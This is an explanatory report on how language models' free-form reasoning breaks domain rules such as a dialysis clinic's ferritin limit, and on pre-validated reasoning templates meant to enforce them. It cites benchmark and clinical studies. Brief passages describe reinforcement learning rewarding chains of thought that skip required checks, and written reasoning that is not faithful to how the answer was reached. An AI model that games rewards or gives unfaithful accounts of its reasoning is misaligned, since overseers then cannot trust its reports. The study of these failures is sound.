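# Why free-form reasoning by language models breaks domain rules, and how pre-validated reasoning templates are used to enforce them

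## What domain rules, free-form reasoning and reasoning templates are

A reasoning template is a fixed sequence of steps, with marked slots for the facts of a case, that a large language model must follow to reach an answer. Developers use such templates where answers must obey rules from outside the model, such as a hospital's dosing protocol, an advertising law or a regulator's checklist. Without a template, the model chooses and words its own intermediate steps. This free-form reasoning often works well, but it can lead to an answer that a rule forbids. Some researchers propose to prevent this with templates checked before use.

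One dosing rule illustrates most of the ideas involved. Patients on hemodialysis often receive iron through a vein, and their clinics measure ferritin, a blood protein that reflects the body's iron stores. When ferritin rises above 1,200 nanograms per milliliter (ng/mL), the clinic must stop the iron because of the risk of iron overload. The rule is part of a hospital protocol that Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025) encoded for a language model in *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework for safe, protocol-adherent clinical decision support*.

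### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software around the network picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

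The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, such as the question, the patient's laboratory values and perhaps the protocol itself. The software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge at any point. The model processes a rule in the prompt as more text, which can make answers that follow the rule more probable but doesn't exclude answers that break it.

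Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt contains either a few worked examples or just an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that both substantially improve performance on complex tasks. All later tokens depend on the steps already written, so sound steps help the model with the rest of its reasoning, but an error can lead to more errors.

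Reasoning models write such chains without being asked because their developers trained them to. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model they describe, the reward depended on a correct final answer and a simple format that put the reasoning before the answer. The team deliberately left the reasoning itself unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

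The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares systems with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until "ground" and sits dry until "drowned". The system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies the answer line by line. The reasoning system, without being told to list three candidates, tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and selects the coffee beans.

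That freedom can let a model reach correct answers without following the rules. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that this kind of training reinforces any chain of thought that yields a correct answer. A chain that left out the ferritin check would earn the full reward on every practice case in which ferritin happened to be low. A tidy chain of thought is also not necessarily faithful, the term researchers use when the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

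### Hard rules and preferences

A domain rule is a requirement that a protocol, law or policy places on an answer, including any exceptions to it. Protocols also contain guidance that is not binding. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from automated planning between hard constraints, which a solution must satisfy to be acceptable, and soft constraints, which only make it less good if broken. In its example of a staff schedule, the rule that a worker can take only one shift at a time is a hard constraint, and the preference for two days off in a row is a soft one.

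Small differences in wording decide which kind a rule is. *Renal Anemia Control in Lithuania*, which describes practice around 2011, presents two rules about iron. Under international guidelines, patients whose ferritin stays above 500 ng/mL "should not routinely" receive additional intravenous iron, which leaves a doctor room to make an exception. The Lithuanian algorithm used the same threshold but required iron to be interrupted above it. Under the protocol of Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues, by contrast, a patient with ferritin of 700 can continue receiving iron every week. General medical knowledge is not enough for a model to determine which of these limits applies in a given clinic, so someone has to supply the local rule.

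Rules can also conflict with other evidence. Consider a patient with ferritin of 1,350 ng/mL and a transferrin saturation of 14%. Transferrin carries iron in the blood, and a low saturation suggests that too little iron is available for making red cells. The low saturation alone would be a reason to give more iron, but the ferritin rule forbids it. Such conflicts are a good test of whether a model follows the rule, because free-form reasoning can produce a plausible medical case for a dose. Boundary and conflict cases made up about a third of the simulated patients in the dialysis study.

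Lee and colleagues observe that instructions in a prompt behave like soft constraints even when their author means them as hard ones. They influence the output, but "adherence is inherently unpredictable and non-deterministic". On that view, writing "never give iron above 1,200" in capital letters changes how likely the model is to comply, but the instruction is still a soft constraint.

### Accuracy, compliance and repeatability

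Papers on this subject often treat one good score as evidence of accuracy, compliance and repeatability, which are three different properties. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer matches a reference answer. An answer is compliant if it breaks none of the domain rules that apply to the case. A system is repeatable if the same input gives the same output on every run. Many papers call this determinism.

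A system can give the same wrong answer every time. If it applies a ferritin limit of 2,100 where the protocol has 1,200, it will recommend more iron for the patient with ferritin of 1,350 at every audit. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports similar behavior in GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model was given a fixed table of gene statistics and asked to select genes by stated criteria, with each prompt run ten times. On a ranking task with borderline cases, each model returned the same set of genes on every run. Gemini's set matched the statistical reference exactly, but GPT-5.2's overlap with it was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's was zero. On another prompt, Claude listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

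Accuracy can also hide a broken rule. If 20 of 1,000 patients have ferritin above 1,200, a system that advises the other 980 correctly but continues iron for those 20 is 98% accurate, even though it broke the hard rule every time the rule applied. Published results show the same problem in less extreme form. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents that use software tools, contained a policy violation. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with listed constraints, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks but satisfied every listed item on only 19.0%. It therefore missed some requirement in at least 24.6% of the tasks despite completing them.

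A system can also obey a rule and still fail at its task. One that stopped iron for everybody would never violate the 1,200 rule, but it would leave iron-deficient patients untreated. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on customer-service tasks and scored prohibitions separately from the rest of the job. On tasks with explicit policy constraints, the systems avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of trials and met all the requirements in 66.8%.

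How closely accuracy matches compliance depends partly on the scoring. On a set of airline tasks, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* reports that 95% to 99% of successful runs were free of violations. The success check compared the final database with the expected one, so a run that made a forbidden change usually failed. The dialysis protocol prescribes a particular action for each test case, so Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues could count an exact match with the protocol as adherence, and a single figure measures both accuracy and compliance. Where a law or policy leaves several answers open, an accuracy score does not measure how often a system broke a rule.

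Repeatability also has to be measured separately, and current commercial models do not offer it by default. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested whether seven models, each accessed through two commercial services, could judge if documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. In October 2026, Suzuki sent the same 70 requests to each of the fourteen deployments five times a day on two days. Every deployment returned differing output for at least one request, and in twelve the verdict itself changed at least once. On one request, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the remaining three. An average would not have shown this variation. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), the overall accuracy of 26 small and medium models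 hardly changed across ten repetitions of a benchmark, but the small models gave consistent answers to only about 50% to 80% of the questions.

### What a template looks like, and the claim made for it

A template for the iron rule might run as follows:

1. The patient's ferritin is [ferritin] ng/mL.
2. Is [ferritin] above 1,200? If so, write "stop intravenous iron" and go to step 4.
3. If not, the transferrin saturation is [saturation]%. Find the dose that the protocol gives for these two values.
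4. State the recommendation and the rule behind it.

The brackets mark slots, which some papers call placeholders. A template library stores many templates, and a selector picks one for each case. Templates in use can be much looser than this one. An example from research on product advertising has six steps, each of which leaves the judging to the model. The model extracts keywords, compares them with each type of violation, checks special conditions, applies the exemptions, concludes, and writes the result in a set format.

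That example comes from *Structuring Reasoning for Complex Rules Beyond Flat Representations* by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), which proposes a method called the Dynamic Adjudication Template. They also make the claim this report examines. They write that "absolute controllability and determinism" are critical in work governed by many rules, and that "Directly using large-model-generated reasoning templates risks violating domain-specific constraints". Their method instead uses a selector that draws on "a curated repository of pre-validated templates", which they say ensures "constraint compliance and process reliability".

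The contrast in that passage is narrower than it looks, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote the templates in the repository. The templates differ in having passed a check, and the meaning of "pre-validated" depends on which check it was. Here the team tried each template on a random 20% of its data and kept those that scored well enough. A lawyer's review or a formal proof would also make a template pre-validated, but would establish something quite different. The team promises compliance and determinism in the passage, but its experiments measure accuracy. For the risk of violations, it cites a survey on hallucination, the tendency of models to produce false statements, and gives no count of violations of its own.

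### Four things a designer can fix

Templates vary widely in strictness. A designer can fix the order of the steps, the form of the output, the permitted answers, or the decision itself. Each constraint added in this order leaves the model fewer choices. The case of the patient with ferritin of 1,350 and saturation of 14% shows what can still go wrong at each level of strictness.

| Fixed in advance | Left to the model | How the patient could still receive iron |
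|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The content of every step and the conclusion | The model records 1,350, then writes that the low saturation justifies a dose |
| Also the form of the output | What goes into each field | The field for iron therapy reads "reduce to 50 mg", an action unknown to the protocol |
| Also the permitted answers | The choice among listed actions | The model picks "100 mg weekly", a listed action meant for other patients |
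| Also the decision | Reading the facts from the record and explaining the result | The model copies ferritin as 135, and the program correctly applies the rule to the wrong number |

The templates of Yang and colleagues work mainly at the first of these levels, which is a weak basis for "absolute controllability". The dialysis system reaches the third level. It takes six values in a strict order, fills predefined fields, and allows only a limited set of actions for each clinical trigger. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues concede that a classical rule engine (ordinary software that applies stored if-then rules) could in theory take over the fourth level. They keep the language model for its explanations and conversations with clinicians.

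Two techniques enforce the middle levels from outside the prompt. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given format or grammar during generation, so the model cannot write an unlisted action. A validator is a separate program that checks the finished output against stated rules. It could catch "100 mg weekly" for this patient by running its own comparison of ferritin with 1,200.

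A template's coverage is the share of possible cases for which it specifies what to do, and gaps are easy to miss. For example, the published iron rules in the dialysis protocol do not cover a patient with a saturation of 15% and ferritin of 500, because the loading course requires ferritin below 200 and the weekly dose requires a saturation of at least 20%. The designer must then choose between abstention, where the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person, and letting the model reason freely.

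## How free-form reasoning comes to break rules

Suppose a model recommends more iron for the patient with ferritin of 1,350 ng/mL. It may have treated the 1,200 limit as one consideration among several, or never compared the two numbers. It may have followed the practice of most clinics instead of this clinic's protocol. The instruction may have lost influence during a long chain of reasoning, or an early error, such as a miscopied lab value, may have affected every later step. Each of these causes would produce the same wrong recommendation, so researchers need separate experiments to tell them apart.

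Most of those experiments use formatting instructions and planning puzzles because a program can check every rule in them. They are better evidence of how violations arise than of how often violations would occur in a clinic or a law office.

### Rules that depend on other rules

Some rules in a protocol take precedence over others. The ferritin limit overrides the dosing rules, and each dosing rule applies only to patients within certain ranges. In the prompt, however, the limit is written as another ordinary sentence, so the model has to infer from the wording which rule governs which.

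*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of such dependencies, using instructions about the layout of a document. One prompt asks for a financial report with an executive summary, which must include a part headed "Highlights" made up of a single sentence containing "YoY" (year over year). A report that has "YoY" somewhere else but no Highlights part breaks the instruction, even though a simple search for "YoY" would find it. Of 606 real prompts from open-source applications that specified an output format, 411 nested at least one requirement inside another.

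The benchmark has 600 prompts at four depths of nesting, and a program checks every constraint. The best of seven leading models satisfied all the constraints on only slightly more than half of the prompts, and accuracy fell sharply as the nesting deepened. The scoring explains some of that fall, because a response that omits a required section automatically fails every constraint in that section. Deeper prompts also have room for more constraints. Still, the individual requirements were as simple as including a word or staying under a length limit, so a lack of specialist knowledge cannot explain the failures.

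An older comparison suggests the same thing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, ran the same models on IFEval, which tests simple, separate constraints, and on ComplexBench, which combines constraints through sequences, conditions and nesting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied 90.6% of the constraints on IFEval and 69.8% on ComplexBench. The tests also differ in other ways, and ComplexBench's scoring counts a constraint as failed if it depends on one the model missed.

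### Checks that never happen

Free-form reasoning has no required steps. A model can recommend a dose without checking whether ferritin is above 1,200, and its reasoning can still look complete.

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated set of rooms. The agent had to reach a red ball while following three rules: a green door had to stay locked, the agent had to be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box had to be in room 3 at some later point. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a plan that ignored the rule about the box. The box was irrelevant to reaching the ball, so a plan aimed only at that goal had no need to include it.

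Li and colleagues manually reviewed more than 1,500 test items and found that models reasoning step by step often focused on planning the content and neglected simple requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. The models also added well-meant material that the instructions excluded, such as an English explanation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. A model in a dialysis clinic would make a similar mistake if it correctly said to stop intravenous iron, then advised considering a small dose anyway because the saturation is low.

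A model can mention a rule in its reasoning and still break it. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) used a separate model to score how closely Qwen3 models' written reasoning related to each constraint. For constraints that involved counting or coordinating parts of an answer, the score had almost no correlation with compliance (about 0.02). Among these constraints, the average score was highest for cases that the model passed with reasoning off but failed with it on. The scoring model came from search technology, so it could detect whether a passage was about a rule but not whether the passage applied the rule correctly. The result still matters for template design, because a compulsory step about ferritin makes the model less likely to skip the subject, but the model can still write down the limit and then recommend a dose.

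### Usual practice in place of the local rule

Hospitals in different countries order different scans for the same complaint. For a suspected stroke, U.S. protocols favor a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, while French ones emphasize early MRI. In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 fictitious cases in which a U.S. guideline conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. In March and April 2025, they tested OpenAI's o3, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the French model Mistral Large on these cases.

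They first asked, without naming any guideline, which scan to perform. Each of the three models gave the U.S. answer in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French changed little: each model gave 24 to 26 U.S. answers. These answers broke no stated rule, but they show that the models default to the U.S. answer and suggest that this default comes from training text rather than the developer's nationality.

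The team then told the models which guideline to use. Of two further versions of the test, one let the model search the web and the other attached the full guideline as a document. The table gives the number of cases out of 30 in which each model followed the intended guideline.

| Model | U.S. guideline, name only | Non-U.S. guideline, name only | Non-U.S. guideline, web search | Non-U.S. guideline, text attached |
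|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| o3 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 9 | 19 | 24 |

The large gain from attaching the text suggests that poor recall caused many of the failures with named guidelines. A model that could not reproduce the French recommendation tended to fall back on the American one. The failures in the last column are closer to true overrides, because each model was given the correct rule and still recommended something else in 3 to 6 of 30 cases. Some of those may be misreadings. The models followed attached U.S. guidelines slightly more often, in 28 to 30 cases, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

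The researchers ran the name-only test through the developers' programming interfaces but the other two versions on the public websites, so the guideline text was not the only thing that changed between them. The abstract also reports accuracy above 90% for every model once the text was attached, but the detailed results give 86.7% for Mistral and exactly 90.0% for DeepSeek across all guidelines.

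MedGemma 1.5, a small model that Google released in January 2026 for medical text and images, still had the problem despite its medical training. With English prompts, it followed the named U.S. guideline in 15 of 30 cases and the named non-U.S. guideline in one.

### Long reasoning that drifts from the instructions

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between reading the instructions and giving its answer. That text also influences the answer, so the instructions become a smaller part of what the model works from.

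In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 420 math prompts, each with one to three extra instructions, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a set phrase. Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 reasoning models, followed all the instructions on only 50.71% of the prompts. Compliance fell as the reasoning grew longer. This could have been because hard problems lead to longer reasoning, but shortening the reasoning directly also improved compliance, though it made the mathematics worse.

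Li and colleagues tested 14 models on IFEval with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and 13 satisfied fewer constraints when they reasoned first. The score of the small model Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. They also measured attention, the internal weights that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. After step-by-step reasoning, the models put less attention on the words of the constraints while writing the answer. The team offers this as a possible partial explanation, since measuring attention does not establish that the shift caused the violations.

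In a June 2026 follow-up, Senthil Kumar used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that the weights and the prompt stayed the same. Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of the five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. It raised the scores of three of four Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent, by 1.48 to 3.33 points, and the fourth model's score did not change. Although these average changes were small, 10% to 24% of prompts switched between pass and fail, depending on the model.

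In both model families, reasoning helped with constraints that required counting or coordinating an entire answer, and it hurt with exact-form constraints, where one stray word or punctuation mark was enough to fail. Longer answers accounted for much of the harm. Among the Qwen3 models, the loss on exact-form constraints was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 points when answers of similar length were compared. Checking a patient against several linked conditions is probably more like the coordination tasks than like avoiding commas. If so, the IFEval results are a weak reason to turn reasoning off in clinical work, but they do support keeping the final answer short and its format fixed.

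Models follow instructions about their reasoning far less often than instructions about their final answer. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions, each with an instruction for either the reasoning or the final answer, such as a word limit, a required language or the JSON data format. On average, the models obeyed 57.3% of the time in the final answer and 15.6% of the time in the reasoning. None ever produced its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals when told to. Extra training on synthetic examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance in its reasoning from 11% to 27%.

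Models like these would probably ignore many template steps meant for their private reasoning, so a designer is more likely to succeed by requiring the steps in the visible answer. But the model may then reason freely in private and fill in the template afterwards, in which case the written steps may not have determined the answer.

### Early errors and how they add up

A model usually treats its earlier mistakes as facts. If it writes that a patient's ferritin is 135 instead of 1,350, every later comparison using that value can be wrong for the patient, even if the model compares the numbers correctly.

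In the rooms puzzle of Mantenoglou and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put down an object while facing a door, which the rules allow only in front of an empty space. The team suggests that the model hallucinated a different situation or failed to track where things were. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, count only the first forbidden move in a plan, because an impossible move leaves no real situation to check the next move against. They treat later errors as consequences of the first.

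Even without such knock-on effects, small error rates add up. If a case requires *n* checks, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, then

P(all checks right) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If a model makes twenty independent checks and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all twenty right in about 67% of cases (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), so about one case in three contains at least one mistake. With 99% accuracy per check, it gets all twenty right in 82% of cases, and with 99.9% accuracy, in 98%. To get all twenty right in 99% of cases, it would need about 99.95% accuracy per check.

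Real errors are not independent, so twenty checks that are each 98% accurate can leave anywhere from 60% to 98% of cases free of mistakes. The share is 98% if all the mistakes occur in the same 2% of cases, perhaps because those patients have badly scanned records. It falls to 60% if no two mistakes occur in the same case, because the twenty 2% error rates then add up to 40% of cases.

Errors that carry forward push the true figure above 67%, because they concentrate several mistakes in one case. A model can also backtrack after a mistake, as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did in its planning, and some wrong checks don't affect the recommendation. Other influences lower the figure. For example, a check that is 98% accurate on isolated questions may be less accurate in the middle of a long case.

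The results of Fu and colleagues can be roughly compared with the formula. Qwen3-14B satisfied, on average, 67% of the instructions in a prompt, and equal numbers of prompts had one, two and three instructions. If the model had an independent 67% chance of satisfying each instruction, it would have satisfied all of them on about 47% of the prompts. It did so on 50.71%, slightly more, as one would expect if failures tend to cluster in the same prompts.

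### Planning with explicit rules

Several of these causes occur together in planning puzzles. The model receives a starting position, a goal and the permitted actions, and must write a sequence of actions. A program then carries out the plan and finds any forbidden step.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) measured how adding one rule to a problem affects language models' planning. It used two well-known puzzles. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and in CoinCollector, an agent moves through a house to find a coin. For each puzzle, the researchers took 100 problems and added one sentence by hand, about 16 words long on average. One added sentence requires the arm to move the yellow block immediately after it moves the red block, which lengthens the plan in the paper's example from four actions to six. The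 table gives the percentage of correct plans when the models planned directly.

| Model | BlocksWorld, without the sentence | BlocksWorld, with it | CoinCollector, without the sentence | CoinCollector, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 89 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 92 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 47 | 8 | 76 | 38 |
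| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 27 | 80 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 96 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 2 | 79 | 36 |

The extra sentence cut success by roughly half in most cases and by about two fifths for Gemini-3-Flash. Not every lost point is a violation of the new rule, because a plan also fails if it includes an invented action or breaks one of the puzzle's original rules. DeepSeek-V3.2's results are evidence against the idea that reasoning harms compliance. It solved 48 of the 100 constrained BlocksWorld problems with thinking on and 8 with thinking off.

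Huang and colleagues also replaced the names of the blocks and actions with meaningless labels such as "object1" and "action3". The logic of the puzzle stayed the same, but models that planned directly did far worse, even before the extra rule was added. Some of their earlier success therefore seems to have come from familiarity with BlocksWorld, much as the neuroradiology answers came from familiarity with American practice.

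The team also had the models translate each problem into a formal planning language and used a conventional solver to find the plan. The extra sentence still lowered performance, with Gemini-3-Flash falling from 97% to 60% on BlocksWorld. The models often encoded the new sentence incorrectly, and the solver could enforce only the rule as they had encoded it.

Mantenoglou and colleagues varied the number of rules by using software that adds one, three, five, seven or ten constraints to a problem while guaranteeing that a solution still exists. In BlocksWorld, o3 found a shortest valid plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other reasoning models in the study also did worse as constraints increased. With ten constraints, most models failed to produce a valid plan of any length on most problems.

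If o3 had an independent 76% chance of satisfying each added constraint, its success rates would have been 44%, 25%, 15% and 6%. The actual rates followed a similar curve but were lower in three of the four cases, although each rests on only 30 runs. They may have fallen faster partly because the software chooses constraints that make the solution longer. In the rooms example, the shortest plan takes 4 actions without the rules and 14 with them, so the model has more rules to obey and more steps in which to make a mistake. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

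Kumar and Cohen studied a simpler question, whether models obey basic rules stated in their instructions. DeepSeek V3 received a complete map of an eight-by-eight grid and had to find a path between two rooms without leaving the grid or walking through a wall. Only 16% of its plans were valid, meaning they broke no rule, and none of the plans reached the goal. The best standard remedy, taking a majority vote over five generated answers, raised the share of valid plans to 59%.

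Kumar and Cohen suspect that the model had the necessary information in its prompt but did not use it consistently. Their results support this. They first made the model write its reasoning as a series of named steps, one of which lists the squares it can enter from its current position. This change alone raised validity from 16% to 40%. They then ran 60 practice problems, found the first forbidden move in each failed plan and added the correct output for that step to the prompt, which raised validity to 89%. The corrections came to about 2,000 characters, whereas 20,000 characters of complete worked solutions had produced only 21% validity.

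The named steps are a simple reasoning template, so this experiment is early evidence that a fixed structure can reduce violations. But with the structure and no corrections, six plans in ten still broke a rule, and in a larger maze DeepSeek V3 reached at most 57% validity even with the corrections.

### Violation rates in clinical and company tasks

The most favorable clinical result comes from *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026, the researchers described 36 simulated patients with cirrhosis, a serious scarring of the liver, to the free versions of four chatbots. Three senior clinicians scored every answer against a seven-item checklist from international guidelines, without knowing which chatbot had written it. ChatGPT received full marks in all 36 cases. Claude averaged 6.97 out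 of 7, DeepSeek 6.94 and Qwen 6.44.

The clinicians also looked for major errors, such as advice to restrict protein when the patient needs it. They found such errors in none of ChatGPT's answers, 2 of Claude's, 4 of DeepSeek's and 11 of Qwen's (31%). Most of the errors concerned protein for patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function caused by liver disease. The guidelines recommend about 1.2 to 1.5 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day and advise against routine restriction, which can worsen muscle loss. Qwen averaged only 5.36 out of 7 for these twelve patients, a weakness that its overall score did not show.

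Several features of the study made compliance easier. The prompt asked for daily protein intake, meal frequency and food restrictions, which pointed the model to some of the checklist items. Liu and colleagues switched on web search and reasoning where the chatbots offered them. The guidelines were international, and no local rule contradicted them. A perfect score on 36 cases also does not rule out violations, since a model with a true error rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in all 36. Liu and colleagues ran each case once, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT would repeat the result.

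The neuroradiology study is the harder test because the required rule conflicts with familiar practice. When given only the name of a non-U.S. guideline, the three general models failed to follow it in 63% to 70% of cases. When given the full text, they failed in 10% to 20%. The second range is the relevant one for a hospital that supplies its protocol in the prompt, although newer models may do better than those of spring 2025.

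The 2026 tests of customer-service systems and software agents described earlier found violations in roughly 1% to 12% of the runs counted, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues' advertising-law experiments do not give a figure for legal violations.

### Whether stronger models are closing the gap

Stronger models generally break fewer rules on a given test, but in 2026 leading models still failed often when many rules interacted. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash solved more BlocksWorld problems than DeepSeek-R1, both with an extra rule (59 against 54) and without it. Adding the rule lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score by 39 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 37. General planning ability had improved between the two models, but the drop from an added rule had stayed about the same.

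Larger models do not reliably follow instructions better, either. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B scored 50.71% on instruction following, while Qwen3-32B scored 43.81% and a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters scored 41.43%.

The newest results depend heavily on the kind of rule. ChatGPT scored perfectly on cirrhosis diets, where the rules were a short list of well-known recommendations. Two months later, Mao and Chen found that no model scored far above 50% on nested constraints, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored even lower on the listed coding constraints in *ANCHOR*.

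Changing the prompt can sometimes help more than changing the model. In one of the mazes Kumar and Cohen used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially reached the goal without breaking a rule in 10% of cases. After they added corrections to the prompt based on the model's failures, it succeeded in 76%.

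## How template libraries store, find and fill in reasoning steps

Kumar and Cohen gave their models named steps suited to particular puzzles. A hospital or a law firm would need many sets of steps, one for each kind of case, and a way to choose among them. Template libraries automate much of this work. First, a language model turns solved problems into general procedures.

### From a solved problem to a stored template

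*Buffer of Thoughts* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later libraries. (A different team, whose first author is also named Yang, created the Dynamic Adjudication Template.) After GPT-4 solves a problem, the system prompts it again to identify the problem type, list the general solution steps and write a template that would work for similar problems. The library stores the template with a short description and one of six categories, such as mathematical reasoning or text comprehension.

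Given a new problem, the model first extracts the key values and constraints and restates the problem in general terms. The software searches the library with this restatement and gives the model the template it finds. The model then fills in the slots and works through the steps.

One published template solves quadratic equations of the form ax² + bx + c = 0, with a, b and c as its slots. The table shows the template before and after a model fills it in for 2x² − 4x − 6 = 0.

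| Stored template | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Compute D = b² − 4ac | D = (−4)² − 4 × 2 × (−6) = 64 |
| If D > 0, there are two real roots; if D = 0, one; if D < 0, two complex roots | 64 > 0, so there are two real roots |
| If D ≥ 0, compute x = (−b ± √D) / 2a; if D < 0, use the formula for complex roots | x = (4 ± 8) / 4, so x = 3 or x = −1 |

The three cases in the second step include every possible value of D, so the template covers every quadratic equation with real coefficients. The model can still fill it in wrongly. If it dropped the minus sign from the 6, it would get D = −32 and correctly follow the template to a pair of complex roots that do not solve the original equation.

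### Finding a template by similarity

*Buffer of Thoughts* searches its library with an embedding model, which converts a piece of text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can score how close two texts are. If x is the restated problem, Dᵢ is the description of template i and f is the embedding model, then

chosen template = the i with the highest Sim(f(x), f(Dᵢ)), provided that this similarity is at least δ

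The threshold δ determines whether the best match is good enough to use, and the paper recommends a value between 0.5 and 0.7. If δ is 0.6 and the closest template scores 0.44, the system treats the problem as new, and the model works from one of three very general templates instead. In a field with hard rules, this fallback would allow something close to free-form reasoning wherever the library lacked a close match.

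Similarity of meaning is also a poor way to choose a template when a rule depends on one number. The records of two dialysis patients with ferritin of 1,150 and 1,250 ng/mL would probably have almost identical embeddings, but the protocol requires the clinic to stop iron for only one of them. The designer would need either a single template that compares the ferritin value with the protocol's limit or a selector that uses more than similarity. For example, the Dynamic Adjudication Template of Yang and colleagues uses a selector trained on which templates gave correct answers.

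*Buffer of Thoughts* uses the same threshold, δ, for additions to the library: it adds a new template only if its description scores below δ against every description already there. This keeps the library small, but it also prevents a better template for a familiar problem from replacing the first one. If a clinic lowered its ferritin limit from 1,200 to 1,000, the new template would have nearly the same description as the old one, so the rule would exclude it. The rule also doesn't test whether the solution behind a template was correct.

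In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 82.4% of cases with the library, compared with 74.0% using Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning, and 11.0% using ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The template for this game is a Python program that tries the possible combinations, so running code explains much of the gain. An earlier method, in which GPT-4 wrote its own program without a template library, reached 64.0%. On school mathematics problems in several languages, the library raised accuracy only from 85.5% to 89.2%.

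The paper also claims better robustness, but it measures this as average accuracy over ten repetitions of a test, which does not establish repeatability.

### Letting the model compose its own structure

*SELF-DISCOVER* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024), which preceded *Buffer of Thoughts* by a few months, uses no stored templates. The model receives about 40 short descriptions of general strategies, such as breaking a problem into parts, and a few examples of the task without their answers. It selects the useful strategies, rewrites them to fit the task and turns them into a list of named fields. It does this once per task, then fills in the same fields for every case.

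On a test that required choosing an action based on what other people believe and want, GPT-4 scored 85% with its own structure and 52% with chain-of-thought prompting. On competition mathematics, its score rose only from 71% to 73%. Human experts could reach the right answer by following 87.5% of the structures that another model, PaLM 2, produced for the mathematics problems. Most of PaLM 2's failures (74.7%) were errors in calculation, which a good structure did not prevent.

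This is close to the direct use of model-generated templates that Yang and colleagues warn against. The accuracy results in *SELF-DISCOVER* do not support that worry. On the test about beliefs, the model's own structures outperformed an earlier method with an expert-designed structure. But the experiments did not count broken rules, so they did not test the warning itself.

A specialist could also turn a structure that the model composes once per task into a pre-validated template by reviewing it before the first real case. Such review would be impractical for the variant in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025), which composes a new plan, structured or unstructured, for every question.

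### Larger libraries and sequences of templates

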